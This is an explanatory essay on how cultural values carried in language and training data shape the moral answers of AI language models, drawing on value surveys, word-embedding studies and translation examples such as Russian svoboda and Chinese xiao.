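# How Cultural Values in Language Enter AI Language Models and Come into Conflict

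## Cultural values, value surveys and the training of language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous quantities of text that reflects the cultures of the people who wrote it. This influence can appear when a model gets the same moral problem in two languages. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) gave one model a family dispute in English and in a standard Chinese translation. A man has been dating a woman, a recovering addict, for six months, and she is pregnant. His wealthy parents refuse to support her financially unless she first takes a paternity test. The model's answer condemned the parents' ultimatum when the story was in English but supported the parents when it was in Chinese.

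The facts of the dispute were the same both times, so the cause lies in the language or the model. The Chinese wording may have associations that the English lacks. The Chinese text the model learned from may express different views about parents and sons than the English text does. The developer may have trained the model more thoroughly in one language than in the other. Or the language in which the model writes out its reasoning may affect the verdict, whatever language the user writes in. The general question is how cultural values get from people's words into a model's answers, and which step is responsible when those answers clash with readers' values.

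### Values, norms and cultures

Psychologists use the word *value* for something broader than an opinion. Oyserman (2015), in *Values, Psychology of*, describes values as internalised structures of thought that guide choices by evoking a sense of right and wrong and of priorities. Schwartz (2022), who studies values across cultures, adds that they are beliefs with feeling attached, concern goals people find desirable, and hold across situations. Norms and attitudes usually concern a particular act or object. For example, loyalty to one's family is a value, while the expectation that a grown son consult his parents before he marries is a norm. A community can keep the norm after the value behind it has weakened, and two communities can express the same value through different norms.

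Geert Hofstede, a Dutch researcher who measured cultures by survey, defined culture as "the collective programming of the mind" that distinguishes the members of one human group from another. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, quote this definition and place the values that members of a society more or less share at its core. A *cultural value* is therefore a view of what is good or important that is common in a group and helps distinguish it from others. The wish for healthy children is not a cultural value in this sense, because nearly all parents share it. Researchers cannot observe cultural values directly. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), a study that put survey questions to ten language models, treats them as abstractions that researchers infer from many individuals' answers.

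A text can express values that its writer does not hold. A press officer, for example, may praise thrift on behalf of a bank without personally valuing it. In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) observe that the values in a text may be the writer's own, an employer's, or those of a community for which the writer speaks, and that people often convey them without noticing. An *embedded value* is one that a text conveys through wording, metaphor or assumption without stating it.

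Another dilemma from Li and colleagues shows both embedded and stated values. A woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her, to stop showering together. The English verdict was against her, on the grounds that she had imposed an "unnecessary restriction" on a private activity that harmed nobody. The premise that harmlessness settles the matter is embedded, because the verdict never states it. The Chinese verdict was in her favor and stated the value behind it, that homeowners "have the right to set basic rules".

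Only the values a language model expresses can be observed. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, a revised version of the 2022 paper, hold that language models reflect the values in their training data and do not weigh moral commitments or make accountable choices. Readers who disagree can still follow the experiments, because they measure the models' answers. "The model's values" is shorthand for the values that its answers regularly express.

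### From answers to country scores

To judge whether an answer leans toward a culture, researchers need a record of what people in that culture think. The usual benchmark is the World Values Survey (WVS), which has covered politics, religion, family and morals since 1981. Academics in each country lead teams that interview a sample of residents, in waves about five years apart. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and included more than 80,000 people in 64 countries and societies, according to the International Household Survey Network's catalogue.

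Question 150 of that wave is a good example of what the survey measures. The interviewer grants that most people think both freedom and security important, then asks which matters more if one has to choose. Johnson and colleagues give the results for two countries:

| | Respondents | Freedom | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,596 | 69.5% | 28.3% |
| Australia | 1,813 | 51.2% | 46.5% |

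An 18-point gap between samples of this size is far too large to be chance, and it separates two rich countries where most people speak English. But freedom came first in both. Hofstede held that a statement about national character should describe without judging, be supported by several independent sources, apply to a statistical majority, and identify a way the population differs from others. "Australians put security first" fails the majority test, so the data support only the claim that Australians put security first more often than Americans do.

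A single question is an unreliable guide to a culture, so researchers combine several. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built the best-known summary of the WVS, a map that places each country by its scores on two axes. The axes come from a factor analysis of ten questions, which identifies those on which countries' answers rise and fall together. *Inglehart's values*, a sheet on the website of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, lists the questions. The axis from traditional to secular-rational values combines the importance of God, the justifiability of abortion, national pride, respect for authority, and whether children should learn obedience and faith or independence and perseverance. The axis from survival to self-expression values combines happiness, willingness to sign a petition, acceptance of homosexuality, trust in other people, and the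 priority given to free speech and a say in government over order and stable prices.

Hofstede's scores began with surveys of IBM staff between 1967 and 1973, in which he found a handful of dimensions along which national groups differed. Of the current six, the two that have attracted most attention are individualism against collectivism, and power distance, which is how far people expect and accept that power is unequal. The other four concern achievement, discomfort with uncertainty, long-term orientation and indulgence. Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* distinguishes individualism from egoism. In an individualist society, people expect individuals to make their own choices, whereas in a collectivist society a person's place in life is set socially.

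The arithmetic is simple enough to show. In the 2013 version of the questionnaire, respondents rate features of an ideal job from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance). Four of those ratings make up the individualism score:

individualism = 35 × (security − personal time) + 35 × (respected job − interesting work) + a constant

Each word in the formula stands for a country's average rating. Lower ratings mean greater importance, so a country scores as more individualist when its people care more about personal time and interesting work than about job security and a job that family and friends respect. Suppose all four averages are 2.0 in one country, and a second country differs only in averaging 1.5 for both personal time and interesting work. The second country scores 35 points higher on individualism, on a scale that conventionally runs from 0 to 100. *LLMs and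 Cultural Values* adds that the value of the constant is unreported, so only differences between countries are meaningful.

Moral Foundations Theory, from moral psychology, describes moral values through a list of concerns, or foundations. Li and colleagues use a version with six: care, equality, proportionality (people should get what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how well statements about each concern describe them. Researchers average each person's ratings for each concern to get six scores, then average those across a sample to get six scores for a country. They also use the foundations to label texts. Li and colleagues did this, and in the paternity dispute the priority moved from equality in English to loyalty in Chinese. They had to split authority into two labels because a single label covered both duty to parents and duty to institutions, which are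 distinct in Confucian ethics.

### What country averages hide

On question 150, the American and Australian averages are 18 points apart, but an Australian is about as likely to disagree with another Australian as with an American. An American and an Australian drawn at random from the samples will give opposite answers about 47% of the time, compared with about 48% for two Australians.

Geert Hofstede's *Values Survey Module*, the web page for his questionnaire, tells people who calculate their own scores that these "do not reveal your culture", because the scores mix the effects of upbringing and personality. The questionnaire is meant for comparing groups that match in everything except culture. This is awkward for AI research, because a language model has no age, job or schooling to match with a person's.

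The sample also matters a good deal. The United States lost much of its individualism score in a 2023 update. *Frequently asked questions*, from The Culture Factor, the consultancy that publishes the scores, gives two reasons: inequality has risen in the US relative to countries like Sweden and the Netherlands, and the original IBM sample consisted mostly of white employees, who still score as more individualist than, for example, Hispanic Americans. To the extent that the second reason is right, the old score partly reflected the culture of one section of Americans.

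It is also doubtful whether the current Hofstede questionnaire measures what it is supposed to. Gerlach and Eriksson tested three of its scales with 22,863 people in 57 countries. They calculated Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that shows whether the answers to a scale's questions vary together; researchers usually look for at least 0.70. Alpha was 0.04 for individualism, 0.31 for indulgence and −0.71 for power distance, where the negative value means that some of the questions were negatively correlated. The resulting country scores correlated only weakly with the official ones (0.17 to 0.28). Most of the participants were students, and Hofstede had blamed badly matched samples for an earlier result of this kind. But the results were little better in a narrower sample of young female students that was much better matched across countries. However, a meta-analysis that Gerlach and Eriksson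 cite found that replications, many of them with other questionnaires, came fairly close to Hofstede's original pattern of countries, though the match has weakened over time. The broad pattern therefore seems better supported than the 24 questions that researchers now put to language models.

Values also change over time. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), countries have kept remarkably stable positions relative to each other since the early 1980s, while populations that grow richer, better educated and longer-lived become more secular and self-expressive. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed WVS answers from over 400,000 people in 76 countries. Their findings suggest that values may have become more different across the globe but more similar within regions, according to the Springer Nature release *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* Variation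 between countries rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on the importance of obedience in children, according to their figures as quoted in *World Value Drift*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Both accounts can be right if countries are moving in much the same direction at different speeds, which would preserve their order but widen the gaps between them. Either way, a survey from 2017 to 2022 is a dated benchmark for a model in use today, and much of the text from which models learn is even older.

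Some cultures extend across national borders. Johnson and colleagues point out that people speak English, Spanish and Russian in many more places than England, Spain and Russia. Studies of language models nevertheless tend to pair each language with one country. *LLMs and Cultural Values* pairs Hindi with India and Arabic with Egypt, and acknowledges that equating culture with country is "a gross simplification". The same study found that official translations of the WVS do not always match exactly. One item is about casual sex in the English questionnaire but about sex outside a formal or marital relationship in the Arabic version, so some of the difference between countries on that item may come from the wording.

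### Pretraining and post-training

A language model starts as a very large set of numbers with arbitrary values. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the model receives stretches of text from its *corpus*, the body of text its developers assembled. For each stretch, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers to make the piece that actually came next a little more probable. Repeating this many times produces a *base model*, which can continue almost any text plausibly.

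The views in the corpus affect the model even though nobody marks them as right or wrong. To predict how a sentence beginning "Between freedom and security, I would choose" continues, a model has to learn what the writers of such sentences tended to choose, and in what contexts. A corpus written mostly by Americans should favour "freedom" more strongly than one written mostly by Australians, assuming that people write roughly as they answer surveys, which is not certain. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Johnson and colleagues tested between June and October 2021, was still close to a model trained only to predict text.

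A base model makes a poor assistant. It may well respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in text. Developers therefore add *post-training*, in which they train the model on example answers, have people or other AI models compare pairs of answers, and adjust the model to produce more of the preferred kind. Some also write principles for the answers to follow. All of these methods introduce someone's judgement. If a rater prefers a reply that tells a young woman to follow her own wishes over one that tells her to ask her parents, that preference pushes the model toward individualism, whatever the corpus contained.

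Several studies have found finished models that lean toward American values. This lean has at least two possible causes, the mix of values in the training data and later tuning by US companies, and *LLMs and Cultural Values* leaves open which is responsible. If the training data is responsible, base models should already lean that way, but if later tuning is, the lean should appear or grow between the base model and the finished assistant.

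In an ordinary conversation, the model's numbers stay fixed and only the input changes. The user picks the *prompt language*, and the model writes out its working in the *reasoning language*, which is often but not always the same. A user can also add *cultural framing* by telling the model which country or culture the answer should reflect. In the paternity case, the prompt language and the reasoning language changed together, so it is impossible to tell from the two verdicts alone which of them mattered.

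### The thesis about training data and translation

Johnson, Panai and colleagues wrote in March 2022 that the cultures in a model's training data "will carry their value alignments with them". They added that *direct translation*, which matches words and sentences without explaining the background they rely on, can often fail to convey a text's deeper values. For evidence, they asked GPT-3 to summarise texts whose values differ from those most common in the United States. They also hypothesised that when one culture supplies most of the data, its mainstream values will influence what the model writes.

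The claims about training data and translation are independent, but if Johnson and colleagues are right about both, nothing, including translation, can fully replace text that people in a culture wrote for each other. Suppose a developer wants a model to know Indian values but has little Hindi text. Translating English web pages into Hindi would add Hindi words but keep much of the English writers' outlook. Translating Hindi books into English would risk losing the values that Hindi readers take from them.

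A culture's values could enter a model during pretraining and then weaken or disappear in post-training, which would limit the thesis without refuting it. If base models trained on very different corpora expressed similar values, that would be stronger evidence against it.

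## How language carries values

A model can inherit a culture's values from text only if the text contains them in a form that a word-predicting program can pick up. A language can carry values through its *code*, meaning the vocabulary, grammar and forms of address that its speakers share, and through its *record*, meaning everything people have said and written in it. The English code, for example, has words for praising ambition and words for mocking it. The record shows how often people praise ambition, whose ambition they praise and in what tone.

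During pretraining, a language model learns only from text people have produced. It infers the rules of the language from the same sentences that express people's opinions. Those rules do influence the model, because distinctions that grammar requires appear constantly in the text. For values, though, what people choose to say probably matters more. The model learns to match how often people say different things, and the rules of the language don't determine how often they say "she earned it" or "who does she think she is?"

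*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis, Cahill and colleagues, 2023) analysed 38,500 short essays written for the TOEFL, a test for learners of English, by native speakers of 35 other languages. All the essays were in English and answered questions from the same set of 28. A program converted each essay into 200 numbers, so that essays with similar wording got similar numbers. For all 35 languages, essays by people with the same native language were closer together than essays by people with different ones. The average gap was small, at 0.018 on a distance scale from 0 to 2. It was larger for low-scoring essays (0.020) than for high-scoring ones (0.016), and grammatical errors did not explain the gap.

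Lewis and colleagues describe such writers as thinking with "semantic accents". But people who share a native language usually also share a country and a school system, so the essays cannot show whether the accent comes from the language itself or from the life its speakers share. Either way, the accent is present in their English writing, and a model trained on the essays could learn it.

### Key words, metaphors and proverbs

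Linguists call a word a *key word* when the way people use it reveals a lot about what matters in their culture. *Meaning, Life and Culture* (Bromhead and Ye, 2020) collects studies of several key words, including Dutch *gezellig* (roughly "convivial" or "cosy") and Italian *carità* ("charity", with Christian values attached). In one chapter, Tatiana Larina discusses English *privacy*, which has no close equivalent in Russian, French, Italian or Polish. "A private person" is a neutral description in English, but the nearest Russian adjectives suggest someone closed or unsociable. Russian has the phrase *chuvstvo loktya* ("sense of elbow") for the comfort of having a companion at one's side.

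Metaphors can convey a value without naming it. In Australia, *tall poppies* are successful people whom others want to cut down to size. *Tall poppies and egalitarianism in Australian discourse* (Peeters, 2004) distinguishes two kinds. The more common kind are people whose success has led to unwarranted self-praise, and who are criticised for it. The less common kind are people who thought success had put them above the law, until the law caught up with them. Peeters treats the phrase as a key word and uses evidence such as its frequency and the words that accompany it to work out what Australians mean by egalitarianism. A companion paper, *Thou shalt not be a tall poppy*, phrases the lesson as a commandment and looks especially at sport and federal politics.

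As Johnson and colleagues point out, knowing the words "tall" and "poppies", and even knowing that they often occur together, is not enough to understand the metaphor. Australians sometimes also use the phrase approvingly, for outstanding scientists they think deserve public recognition, and there are tall poppy awards. Because the words are the same in both uses, only the surrounding text shows whether the writer approves.

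Haslam and Haghani (2025), in *Australia and New Zealand are plagued by 'tall poppy syndrome'*, argue that the Japanese saying "the nail that sticks out gets hammered down" expresses a different value from tall poppy syndrome, though the two sound similar. In the Japanese saying, the fault is being different, and the aim is to preserve harmony. An unsuccessful eccentric, for example, would stick out in this sense without being a tall poppy. Haslam and Haghani contrast the saying with the Law of Jante, ten rules that the Danish-Norwegian novelist Aksel Sandemose invented and that Scandinavians still cite. Under those rules, the fault is thinking oneself better than others, and the aim is equality. They place Australia closer to Scandinavia than to Japan in this respect.

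The American proverb usually contrasted with the tall poppy is "the squeaky wheel gets the grease", which Johnson and colleagues read as valuing individual assertiveness. The match is loose because the American proverb is about complaining rather than succeeding, and a person could consistently believe that complaints work and that winners should be modest. Haslam and Haghani support the contrast better when they observe that Americans favour rewarding tall poppies more strongly than Australians do. They explain this by power distance, which is higher in the United States. Both countries are individualist, but Australians are expected to be distinct without claiming higher status, while Americans are more comfortable raising themselves above others.

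Proverbs are weak evidence by themselves. English has "the squeaky wheel gets the grease", but it also has "empty vessels make the most noise". A proverb shows that a thought is familiar, but not how many people agree with it or whether they still do. Larina compares an old English proverb, which warns against giving advice or salt before anyone asks for it, with a Russian one that says every piece of advice is good. But she adds that young Russians are becoming less tolerant of advice.

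### Forms of address and kinship terms

Some languages make it hard to speak without indicating rank or closeness. A French speaker has to choose between *tu* and *vous*. Korean speakers choose verb endings according to their relationship with the listener. Mandarin has separate everyday words for an older brother (*gege*) and a younger one (*didi*), so someone translating "my brother" from an English story often has to find out or guess which he is.

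Training on these languages gives a model constant practice in judging relative social rank. But not every speaker who uses deferential language values deference. A Korean employee can use the correct polite ending while despising the boss. Danish still has a formal pronoun, *De*, but Danes now address nearly everyone with the informal *du*, so a grammar book alone would make Danish society seem more formal than recorded usage does.

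Larina finds similar differences in Russian pronouns. An English speaker asks "Do I know you?", while a Russian asks "Are we acquainted?" A Russian who went to the theatre with one friend says, literally, "we with a friend went". Larina argues that such habits help to form a "we-identity". But they may equally be conventions that speakers repeat without thinking of togetherness, just as English speakers treat *everybody* as singular without meaning to stress individuality.

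### Word pairings and silences

Values also show in which words people habitually use together, and programs can measure this. A *word embedding* is a list of numbers that a program gives to a word based on the words that occur near it, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, used embeddings to study how people have understood social class. Subtracting the numbers for *poor* from the numbers for *rich* gives a direction that runs from poverty to wealth. A researcher can then see where *opera* or *boxing* falls along it, even if no writer ever said that opera is for the rich.

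Some word pairings, like clouds and rain, are harmless, but others carry a judgement. Johnson and colleagues give the example of text linking *nurse* with *woman* and *doctor* with *man*. They also cite a test of GPT-3 in which 66% of its continuations about Muslims involved violence, compared with about 15% for Christians. The rules of English don't require these pairings, since "she is a doctor" is as correct as "he is a doctor".

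What people leave unsaid is harder to detect. Larina asked people to imagine a child without a hat at a bus stop, in bitter cold and strong wind. Of 70 British participants, 90% said they would say nothing, and some explained that it was none of their business. Of the Russians, 95% thought it acceptable to tell the child to put on a hat or raise a hood, and some were eager to offer their own scarf. The gap is very large, though the percentages measure slightly different things, because a person can think advice is acceptable and still not give it.

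Larina found a smaller difference when people invited a friend to a birthday party. None of the 70 English participants used an imperative such as "Come to my party", but 24% of the Russians did. Most English participants (60%) asked whether the friend would like to come, while most Russians (56%) made a statement, such as "I'm inviting you" or "I'll be glad if you come".

British conversation contains few examples of strangers advising children about clothing, so a model trained on it would learn that such advice is improbable. But the conversations would not show why people stay silent. They may think a remark would be rude, think the point is too obvious to mention, or not care. Johnson and colleagues suggest that what a model leaves out may also reveal its leanings, but these omissions are ambiguous in the same way.

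### The natural semantic metalanguage

Anyone who explains a Russian or Japanese value in English has to use English words, which have their own associations. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka designed the *natural semantic metalanguage* (NSM) to avoid this problem, and developed it with Cliff Goddard and others. It is a small vocabulary of basic meanings, called *semantic primes*, that its users believe every language can express. Their 2014 list, which Bromhead and Ye reprint, has 65 primes, including I, SOMEONE, PEOPLE, GOOD, BAD, THINK, WANT, SAY, BECAUSE, NOT and LIKE.

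The method mainly produces *explications*, which paraphrase a word's meaning using primes, and *cultural scripts*, which state norms in the same way. A script for the Australian attitude to tall poppies might be: "It is bad if someone thinks like this: I am very good, other people are not like me." A script for the Japanese nail would have to name a different fault, perhaps: "It is bad if someone does not do the same as other people." The paraphrases are clumsy, but they show a difference that the two metaphors obscure.

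Larina uses a script by Goddard and Wierzbicka to explain English manners. According to the script, it is good if a person doing something can think "I am doing this because I want to do it", and not that they are doing it because someone else wants them to. This would explain why English speakers turn orders into questions like "Could you close the door?" and hesitate to give advice even when it would help.

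Critics doubt that the primes are universal. Van Driem (2004), in *Meaning and universal grammar*, a review of two volumes of NSM research, objects that Nepali has no word that means the same as English *feel*. It uses two verbs for touching and an impersonal construction for the mental sense. NSM researchers reply that a word only has to match a prime in one of its senses. They also allow two primes to share a word, as DO and SAY do in Samoan *fai*. Van Driem answers that the search for primes could hardly fail with so much latitude. Proponents' claims vary in strength, and NSM Approach's *NSM in a nutshell* states that the primes are found in "most (possibly all)" languages.

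*Reductive paraphrase and meaning* (Riemer 2006) challenges the assumption that a good definition uses simpler terms than the word it defines. A Georgian chemist who knows hardly any English could explain the Georgian word for water to an English speaker by writing "H2O". The formula is more technical than the word, but it works because the English speaker already knows it. Riemer argues that explanations succeed through prior knowledge, not because their terms are simple on some universal scale. NSM researchers can reply that the primes are innate and so always known, but the dispute then becomes whether they are innate.

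Despite these objections, the method can still be useful for describing values, because it forces an analyst to say exactly what a word or norm implies. Van Driem himself calls its way of paraphrasing "the way forward" for charting differences in meaning. But even a carefully worded script is still a hypothesis about what people think. Researchers need surveys, experiments or a large body of text to find out how many people think that way.

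### Large comparisons of word meaning

In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) tested how closely dictionary equivalents match in use. They took 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages from ten families and computed word embeddings from each language's Wikipedia. For each meaning and pair of languages, they found the 100 words closest to it in one language, looked up their translations, and checked whether these were similarly close to it in the other language.

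English *beautiful*, for example, is similar to *colourful* (0.55), *love* (0.53) and *delicate* (0.51). The French equivalents of those three words are less similar to *beau* (0.22, 0.32 and 0.20). The alignment score is the correlation between the similarities in the two languages, averaged over both directions. A score of 1 means that the neighbours form the same pattern in both languages, and 0 means that the patterns are unrelated.

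| Words | Average alignment |
|---|---|
| Best-aligned words for numbers, time and close kin | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| *food* | 0.42 |
| *dog* | 0.37 |
| *sad* | 0.32 |
| *move* | 0.14 |
| *feather*, *branch* | 0.12 |

As a baseline, Thompson and colleagues compared English with English, using two different collections of text, and the average score was only 0.53. The measure is therefore noisy and also depends on what each collection contains. Its scores correlated moderately with people's ratings of how well words translate (0.33 for 201 Dutch–English pairs and 0.29 for 192 Japanese–English pairs).

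The scores followed cultural lines, which noise alone would not explain. Thompson and colleagues compared 39 societies on 92 non-linguistic traits, such as how people obtain food, marry and organise their settlements. The more traits two societies shared, the better their words aligned, even after allowing for distance and the languages' common ancestry. Culture, history and geography together accounted for about 36% of the variation in alignment. The link with culture was strongest for words about food and drink (a correlation of 0.29) and time (0.27), and was not statistically significant for words about emotion and cognition. These results connect words with ways of life, but they don't measure values directly, and how far values follow from a way of life is a separate question.

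Words for values tend to be abstract, and two studies disagree on whether abstract words match less well across languages than concrete ones. Thompson and colleagues found no relationship between concreteness and how well words match. Lewis and colleagues, who also analysed Wikipedia in 35 languages, found a strong one when they sorted words into ten groups by concreteness. Words like *food* and *body* matched better than words like *injustice* and *democracy*. Lewis and colleagues attribute the difference to method. Thompson and colleagues compared each word with its 100 nearest neighbours, whereas Lewis and colleagues compared words with both near and distant ones, in a much larger sample.

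Languages also differed most in the distant comparisons. Words about food cluster together across languages, as do words about religion, but the distance between clusters varies. Lewis and colleagues ask whether people who write about family also tend to link it with mountains, health, tragedy or injustice. Embedded values plausibly lie in links like these. The tall poppy metaphor, for example, links gardening to social rank.

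*Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues, 2019) compared 24 emotion concepts across 2,474 languages. It used *colexification*, which occurs when one word covers two concepts. Hungarian *hét*, for example, means both "seven" and "week". If many languages in a family use the same word for two emotions, their speakers presumably see those emotions as related. The resulting networks of related emotions differed considerably between the 20 language families, though families closer together geographically had more similar networks. All the families distinguished emotions mainly by whether they are pleasant and how much they arouse the body.

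Colexification belongs to the code because it concerns which meanings a word can have, while embeddings reflect the record because they depend on how often people use a word and which words appear near it. Thompson and colleagues tested both measures on their own data. Cultural similarity predicted alignment in the embeddings but had no significant relationship with colexification. Embeddings also explained 6.5 times as much of the variation in the Dutch–English ratings as colexification did. This is some of the best evidence that cultural differences show more in what people say than in the meanings their words can have, although colexification captures only a small part of a code and leaves out grammar and forms of address.

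### Linguistic relativity

Even if words reflect a culture's concerns, it doesn't follow that they determine what its members value. The wider debate is about *linguistic relativity*, the idea that the language people speak influences how they think. Benjamin Lee Whorf, the American linguist most closely associated with it, held that our linguistic systems organise our categories, and that we don't find them in the world because they "stare every observer in the face". In the strongest version of the idea, language determines thought, while in weaker versions it only makes some thoughts easier or more habitual.

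Vocabulary can follow people's concerns without shaping them. Thompson and colleagues note that languages in colder climates are more likely to have separate words for ice and snow, a case where the need came before the words. Russian has no single noun equivalent to *privacy*, but young Russians have started to say *lichnoye prostranstvo* ("personal space"), so the lack of a word did not stop them from wanting it. French has no such noun either, but the French Civil Code has protected *la vie privée* (private life) since 1970.

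Survey evidence also counts against the strong version. Attitudes to religion and sexuality have changed greatly within a few decades in many countries whose languages have barely changed, and speakers of the same language often disagree. An Australian who grew up with the phrase "tall poppy", for example, can think it petty to cut successful people down.

The weaker versions are still unresolved. Lewis and colleagues suggest that once a language makes an association available, speakers reinforce it by using it, even if it began by accident, as when two unrelated words come to sound alike. They cite research suggesting that speakers of different languages may perceive, remember and learn about the world differently. But their own data are correlational, and they call for experiments to establish what causes what. Even a proven effect on memory or perception would not by itself show that language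 affects values.

A child in Sydney learns about success from parents, playgrounds and football as well as from words, and can compare a saying with experience. A base model trained only on text has no such experience. Thompson and colleagues observe that representations built from text include people's direct experience only to the extent that language reflects it. Language could therefore influence a model's expressed values much more strongly than it influences any speaker's, and the failure of the strong version for humans does not rule this out.

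### One language, many cultures

A language cannot explain differences between people who share it. Australians and Americans speak nearly the same language, but differ in how they see tall poppies (conspicuously successful people) and in how often they put security first. Sometimes, though, a phrase marks a shared outlook. Goddard (2009), in *Not taking yourself too seriously in Australian English*, argues that "taking yourself too seriously" is frowned on in the mainstream speech cultures of both Australia and Britain, perhaps more so in Australia. Local words can also identify a community. In Singapore's colloquial English, young people say *bojio*, roughly "why wasn't I invited?", when they discover that their friends went out without them.

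The same holds for Spanish. People in Navarre use words such as *chirrinta* and *ciriquiar*, which may come from Basque and which most Spanish dictionaries omit. Shared forms of address can also differ in meaning. In most of Spain, people use *usted* to show respectful distance, but people in parts of Colombia also use it with spouses and close friends. A model that learned only that *usted* is formal would misinterpret it as a sign of distance between Colombian spouses.

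Large comparisons of languages mostly overlook these differences. Thompson and colleagues and Lewis and colleagues each treat a language's Wikipedia as a single sample, so the English sample combines writing by Americans, Australians, Indians and many people who use English as a second language. A language model can distinguish between these groups when the text contains clues, such as spelling, place names or a phrase like "fair go", and can then predict what writers from that community would say. When a user writes in standard English without such clues, the model relies mostly on the overall mix of its training text.

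Written Arabic differs from spoken Arabic. Writers from Morocco to Iraq share Modern Standard Arabic, but at home people speak regional varieties that Arabic speakers from elsewhere can find hard to follow. A corpus of Arabic books and newspapers would contain relatively little of the language in which Moroccans or Iraqis joke, quarrel and bring up their children.

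## What direct translation leaves behind

A translator can find an equivalent for every word in a sentence and still lose much of what the sentence conveyed to its first readers. This matters for language models because developers usually have far more text in English than in other languages, and often translate the English to fill the gap. In *Culture and Values in LLMs*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, Yang quotes a definition of translation as "a process which occurs between cultures rather than simply between languages". The difficulty of translating between cultures depends on which parts of a text's meaning the translation has to keep.

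### Layers of equivalence

The most basic layer of meaning is reference, the things and events that words pick out. Connotation is the feeling or judgement that words carry, which differs between "thrifty" and "stingy" even when they refer to the same spending habits. Words can also mark the social relation between speakers, as French *tu* and *vous* do and English "you" does not. A further layer is the act a speaker performs by saying something. An Arabic speaker who answers an invitation with *inshallah* ("if God wills") may be expressing a sincere hope or politely declining. If he is declining, the translation "I hope so" leaves out the refusal. To recognise the refusal, a listener needs shared background, meaning what people in that community usually do and expect each other to know.

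In the 1960s, Eugene Nida, an American linguist who advised Bible translators, distinguished two goals of translation. *Formal equivalence* stays as close as possible to the form and content of the original. *Dynamic equivalence* aims to make new readers respond much as the first readers did. In his letter to the Romans, Paul tells Christians to greet one another with a holy kiss. A formal translation keeps the kiss, perhaps with a footnote. J. B. Phillips's English version replaces it with a hearty handshake, which Nida thought quite natural.

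Either choice can mislead readers who want to learn about the original culture. The handshake conveys the warmth but misrepresents how early Christians greeted each other. The kiss is accurate, but readers without the background may misunderstand it. Direct translation amounts to formal equivalence without the footnote. Dynamic translation would not solve the problem, because a language model trained on it would learn to attribute the readers' customs to the people in the text.

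### "Freedom" and *svoboda*

Dictionaries give *svoboda* as the Russian for "freedom". Wierzbicka (1997), in *Understanding cultures through their key words*, paraphrases both words in her metalanguage of basic meanings. The paraphrases share one component and differ in the rest:

| Component of meaning | *freedom* | *svoboda* |
|---|---|---|
| If I want to do something, I can do it | yes | yes |
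| Nobody can forbid or compel me just because they want to | yes | no |
| I don't have to do what I don't want to do | yes | no |
| I needn't feel that what others do or say stops me doing things my way | no | yes |
| The person feels something good because of this | no | yes |
| This is good for the person | yes | no |
| It is bad if someone lacks this | yes | no |

*Svoboda* and "freedom" differ more in connotation than in what they refer to. Russians use *svoboda* for freedom of the press and freedom of conscience, though the novelist Kaverin also used it for the way an aeroplane flew round the clouds, where English needs "ease". Russian dictionaries define *svoboda* partly by contrast with words for cramping and constraint, and Wierzbicka compares it to the pleasure a baby feels when its swaddling clothes come off. She associates English "freedom" with privacy, individual rights and being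 left alone.

A translated word can also imply a different relation between people. In many of Wierzbicka's Russian examples, one person gives another "full" *svoboda*, as when a man in Pushkin lets little Sasha run wild. She argues that this fits badly with English "freedom", which implies independence from other people. She overstates the contrast, since English speakers readily say that a boss gave them complete freedom. Still, translation may change the act being described, because someone who grants *svoboda* lifts a restraint they could have kept, while an English speaker who demands freedom usually claims something that everyone ought to have.

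Wierzbicka points to a shared background of despotic tsars and law that did not apply equally to everyone. People in such a country may see law as one more constraint, whereas in the English idea, law protects each person's freedom. The dissident Andrei Amalrik wrote that most Russians understood the word *svoboda* as a synonym for disorder. The published English translation renders *svoboda* as "freedom", so an English reader could easily conclude that Russians despised what English speakers call freedom, though Amalrik was writing about a different word.

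Much of Wierzbicka's evidence comes from dictionaries, nineteenth-century literature and essays on the Russian character, so it does not reliably show what most Russians think today. Some of her limits on usage are also too strict. She rules out *svoboda ot goloda* for "freedom from hunger", but the Russian text of the United Nations' 1966 covenant on economic and social rights uses that phrase. Official translation can evidently give a word uses it did not have in novels.

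### *Xiao* and "respect for parents"

The Chinese word *xiao* is usually translated as "filial piety". Translating it as "respect for parents" loses more of its meaning. Respect is part of *xiao*, and in the *Analects* Confucius complains that people now call it *xiao* merely to feed their parents, though they feed their dogs and horses too. But the classical duty also includes caring for parents in old age, mourning them properly and continuing the family line. Mencius considered having no descendants the worst failure of *xiao*. A son who is always courteous to his elderly parents but leaves them without help respects them in the ordinary English sense, yet fails in *xiao*.

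"Respect for parents" also sounds milder than *xiao*. Calling someone *buxiao* ("unfilial") condemns their character, while calling them "disrespectful" may only describe their tone of voice. Unlike respect, which can be mutual, *xiao* is what a child owes a parent. Chinese families play a central role in supporting the old, and since 2013 the law has required people who live apart from elderly relatives to visit or contact them often. Still, "obedience to parents" would be no better a translation, because Chinese people disagree about how much obedience *xiao* requires.

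### Measurement invariance

Survey researchers face the same problem when they translate a questionnaire. The WVS asks how important family is in people's lives. The usual Polish word for family is *rodzina*, which, according to Wierzbicka, normally includes aunts, uncles and cousins. She quotes a Polish woman who could rely on her "closest family" to help her get a refrigerator. The woman meant her parents' siblings, their spouses and their families. Poles and Americans who rate family equally highly may therefore be rating different groups of people.

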